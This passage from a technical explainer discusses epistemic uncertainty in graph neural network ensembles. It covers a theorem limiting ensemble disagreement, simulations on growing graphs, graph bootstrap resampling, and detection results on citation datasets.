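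We can check that such a large variance is possible. Let half the networks raise their predictions by 0.14 at each step along the tail and the other half lower them by the same amount. The squared difference at each of the ten links is about 0.02, so the energy is 0.2. The total variance is 0.02 × (1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100) = 7.7, and the last node alone has a variance of 2. (If the predictions were probabilities, their variance could be at most 0.25 at each node, and the bound would be no restriction.)

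**The theorem matters even with ordinary smoothing.** In the three-node path, the predictions at the two ends remain 0 and 1, so the nodes are still distinguishable, but ensemble members have little room to disagree about the middle node. The same smoothing that helps a two-layer GCN classify papers could therefore limit disagreement in an ensemble of such networks. This problem differs from over-smoothing at 16 or 64 layers, and choosing a shallow network doesn't avoid it.

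Vieira and colleagues also illustrated the effect on a path of 100 nodes, some of them labelled. At the nodes between the labelled ones, predictions from networks that ignored the graph differed widely from one another. Predictions from GCNs differed less, and those from deeper GCNs barely differed.

### What the bound leaves unexplained

It is unknown whether the bound is tight on real graphs, because Vieira and colleagues do not report its values for their datasets. They expect $\rho$ to be small in message-passing networks, partly because Cai and Wang proved that Dirichlet energy decays with depth if the weights are small enough. But that result concerns embeddings, and a final layer with large weights could turn small differences between embeddings into large differences between predictions.

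The theorem also covers only node predictions. Ensembles gained little on MolHIV and QM9 too, where each prediction is for a whole molecule, so smoothness between neighbouring predictions can't be the direct reason there. Kirsch's results on images are another reason to look for additional causes.

Even on PEMS, the theorem doesn't explain why the ensemble did worse than the Bayesian GCN, since it applies to both. Vieira and colleagues suggest that ensemble members learn different weights that give nearly the same function, while the Bayesian GCN samples weights around one solution and produces more varied predictions. The theorem limits how far any set of networks can disagree, but it doesn't determine how close to that limit they will be after training.

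Heterophily may let ensemble members disagree more, because a network that fits a heterophilic graph has to give linked nodes different predictions. Chameleon is heterophilic and had the largest gain, which fits this idea. However, such graphs can also raise $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, so the spare energy does not necessarily grow. Vieira and colleagues call the heterophily explanation a plausible mechanism, not a consequence of the theorem, and one dataset can't settle whether it is right.

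### A test with growing graphs

Disagreement between random starts is only part of epistemic uncertainty. A different sample of training data would also change the predictions, and a standard ensemble doesn't measure this because all its members train on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) separates the two parts by training several networks on each of several resampled datasets. Differences in predictions between datasets measure the effect of the data, and differences within a dataset measure the effect of the random start. The paper concludes from tests on non-graph data that the random start contributes more, which would explain why deep ensembles often work well.

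Resampling a graph is harder because its nodes depend on each other. It's also harder to say what more data would mean, since adding nodes to a graph can change the process that generates the links. In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues dealt with this by simulating graphs in which every smaller graph is part of a larger one and follows the same random process. They call an uncertainty estimate consistent if it meets two conditions as such a graph grows:

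- Its expected epistemic uncertainty, averaged over nodes, never rises and at some point falls.
- Its predictions concentrate on the best possible prediction for each node.

The second condition is necessary because networks could otherwise agree more and more on a wrong answer. Together, the conditions make epistemic uncertainty disappear with enough data, which did not happen in most of the evidential models in the same study.

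In the main simulation, each node has a hidden position between 0 and 1, and two nodes at distance $d$ are linked with probability $e^{-15d}$, so nodes 0.1 apart have a 22% chance of a link. A node's position also influences which of seven classes it belongs to and the values of its 12 noisy features. The graphs grow in six steps from 500 to 10,000 nodes, and 5% of the nodes have training labels at each size.

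### Training on resampled graphs

Meneghini and colleagues propose graph bootstrap ensembles, which keep all nodes, features and labels but draw new links. The method adapts a procedure from *LOBSTUR* (Jeong and Donnat, 2025). To estimate the probability of a link between nodes i and j, it finds the 20 nodes most similar to i and computes the fraction of them that link to j. It then does the same with i and j exchanged and averages the two fractions. If 6 of the 20 nodes similar to i link to j, and 4 of the 20 similar to j link to i, the probability is (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. The method includes each possible link independently with its estimated probability. It makes 25 graphs this way and trains four networks on each.

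Keeping all nodes avoids a weakness of ordinary resampling, which draws training examples at random with replacement and so gives each network only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this resampling made their ensembles worse.

As the graph grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, epistemic uncertainty fell by 94% for GCNs, 91% for APPNP and 61% for GATs. It did not fall consistently for standard ensembles of ten networks trained on the original graph from different initializations. In a second simulation, where nodes belong to seven communities, it fell by 94% for GCNs, 92% for APPNP and 34% for GATs, though for GATs it rose again beyond an intermediate graph size.

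A formula from Jain and Bates gives a rough estimate of the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty. For independent data and a correctly specified model, this uncertainty is inversely proportional to the number of examples once that number is large, so twenty times as many examples would reduce it by 95%. The results for GCNs and APPNP are close to this. No such theorem exists yet for resampled graphs.

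### Why the comparison is not yet conclusive

The standard ensembles may not have been a fair baseline. Averaged over the six sizes of the main simulation, they were much less accurate with two of the three types of network:

| Network | Standard ensemble | Resampled graphs |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| GAT | 73.1% | 93.1% |
| GCN | 90.2% | 93.2% |

The resampled graphs had nearly the same number of links and the same homophily as the originals, so resampling alone doesn't obviously explain such large gaps. The uncertainty results also differed. Predictions from networks trained on the same resampled graph from different starts increasingly agreed as the graph grew, but predictions from networks trained on the original graph didn't. Meneghini and colleagues attribute this to resampling, but each network was trained on only one graph, and the resampled and original graphs are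 statistically very similar. A difference in how well the networks were trained might explain both results, although this is less likely for GCNs, whose accuracy gap was small.

The evidence for the second consistency condition is also weaker than for the first. Meneghini and colleagues compared predictions from resampled graphs with predictions from fresh graphs drawn from the true process, using a distance that is at most 1. If both sets of predictions concentrated on the best possible ones, the distance would shrink towards zero. It stayed at about 0.21 for GCNs and about 0.29 for APPNP, and rose from 0.45 to 0.62 for GATs. A distance that doesn't shrink means at least one of the two sets isn't concentrating on the best predictions, although Meneghini and colleagues interpret the GCN and APPNP values as good agreement.

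The simulated graphs are also unusually dense. The average number of links per node rose from 62 to 1,245 as the graph grew, so each node took its average over about twenty times as many neighbours, and random changes to its links mattered far less. Papers in a citation graph don't gain links nearly that fast, so the uncertainty in their embeddings might fall much more slowly. We can't run the test on Cora or PubMed because we can't draw larger versions of them from a known process.

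### Resampling real citation graphs

In the simulations, the method identified similar nodes by their hidden positions, which are unknown for real graphs. For real graphs, Meneghini and colleagues counted nodes as similar if they shared many neighbours, and the resampled graphs were quite different from the originals. On Citeseer, the share of links between papers on the same topic fell from 74% to 45%. PubMed, originally one connected graph, broke into about 1,280 pieces.

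This is partly because most papers have few links. Suppose two linked papers have three links each. The second paper has only two neighbours besides the first, so at most 2 of the 20 papers similar to the first can link to it. The same is true the other way round, so the original link gets a probability of at most 0.1. Most links between such papers therefore disappear, and others replace them.

Training GCN ensembles on resampled graphs has a mixed effect on detection. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) of epistemic uncertainty for these ensembles and for standard GCN ensembles.

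| Test | Ensemble | CoraML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out topics | Standard | 81.0 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| Left-out topics | Resampled | 68.3 | 35.5 | 56.8 |
| Word noise | Standard | 61.4 | 46.1 | 60.4 |
| Word noise | Resampled | 47.9 | 15.4 | 51.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard | 54.0 | 58.1 | 37.5 |
| Gaussian noise | Resampled | 98.3 | 97.0 | 78.0 |

Resampling greatly improved detection of Gaussian noise but worsened results on the other two tests. Detection of left-out topics may have suffered because papers on the missing topic no longer mostly cite each other. Accuracy on familiar papers also fell, from 81.6% to 68.7% on CoraML.

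The Gaussian noise results show how an ensemble can partly compensate for the overconfidence caused by the last layer. On CoraML, the aleatoric score of the standard GCN ensemble had an AUROC of only 8.0%, so its members were usually more confident about noise than about real papers. But very confident networks may still choose different topics, and this disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty. Networks trained on the same graph didn't disagree reliably enough to identify the noise, whereas those trained on different graphs did.

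Resampling is slow on large graphs. Creating the 25 graphs took about half a minute for CoraML but 2.3 hours for ogbn-arxiv, and the method then has to train 100 networks. Jeong and Donnat also found their original procedure very slow on ogbn-arxiv and have begun testing a version that divides the graph into blocks and resamples within each.
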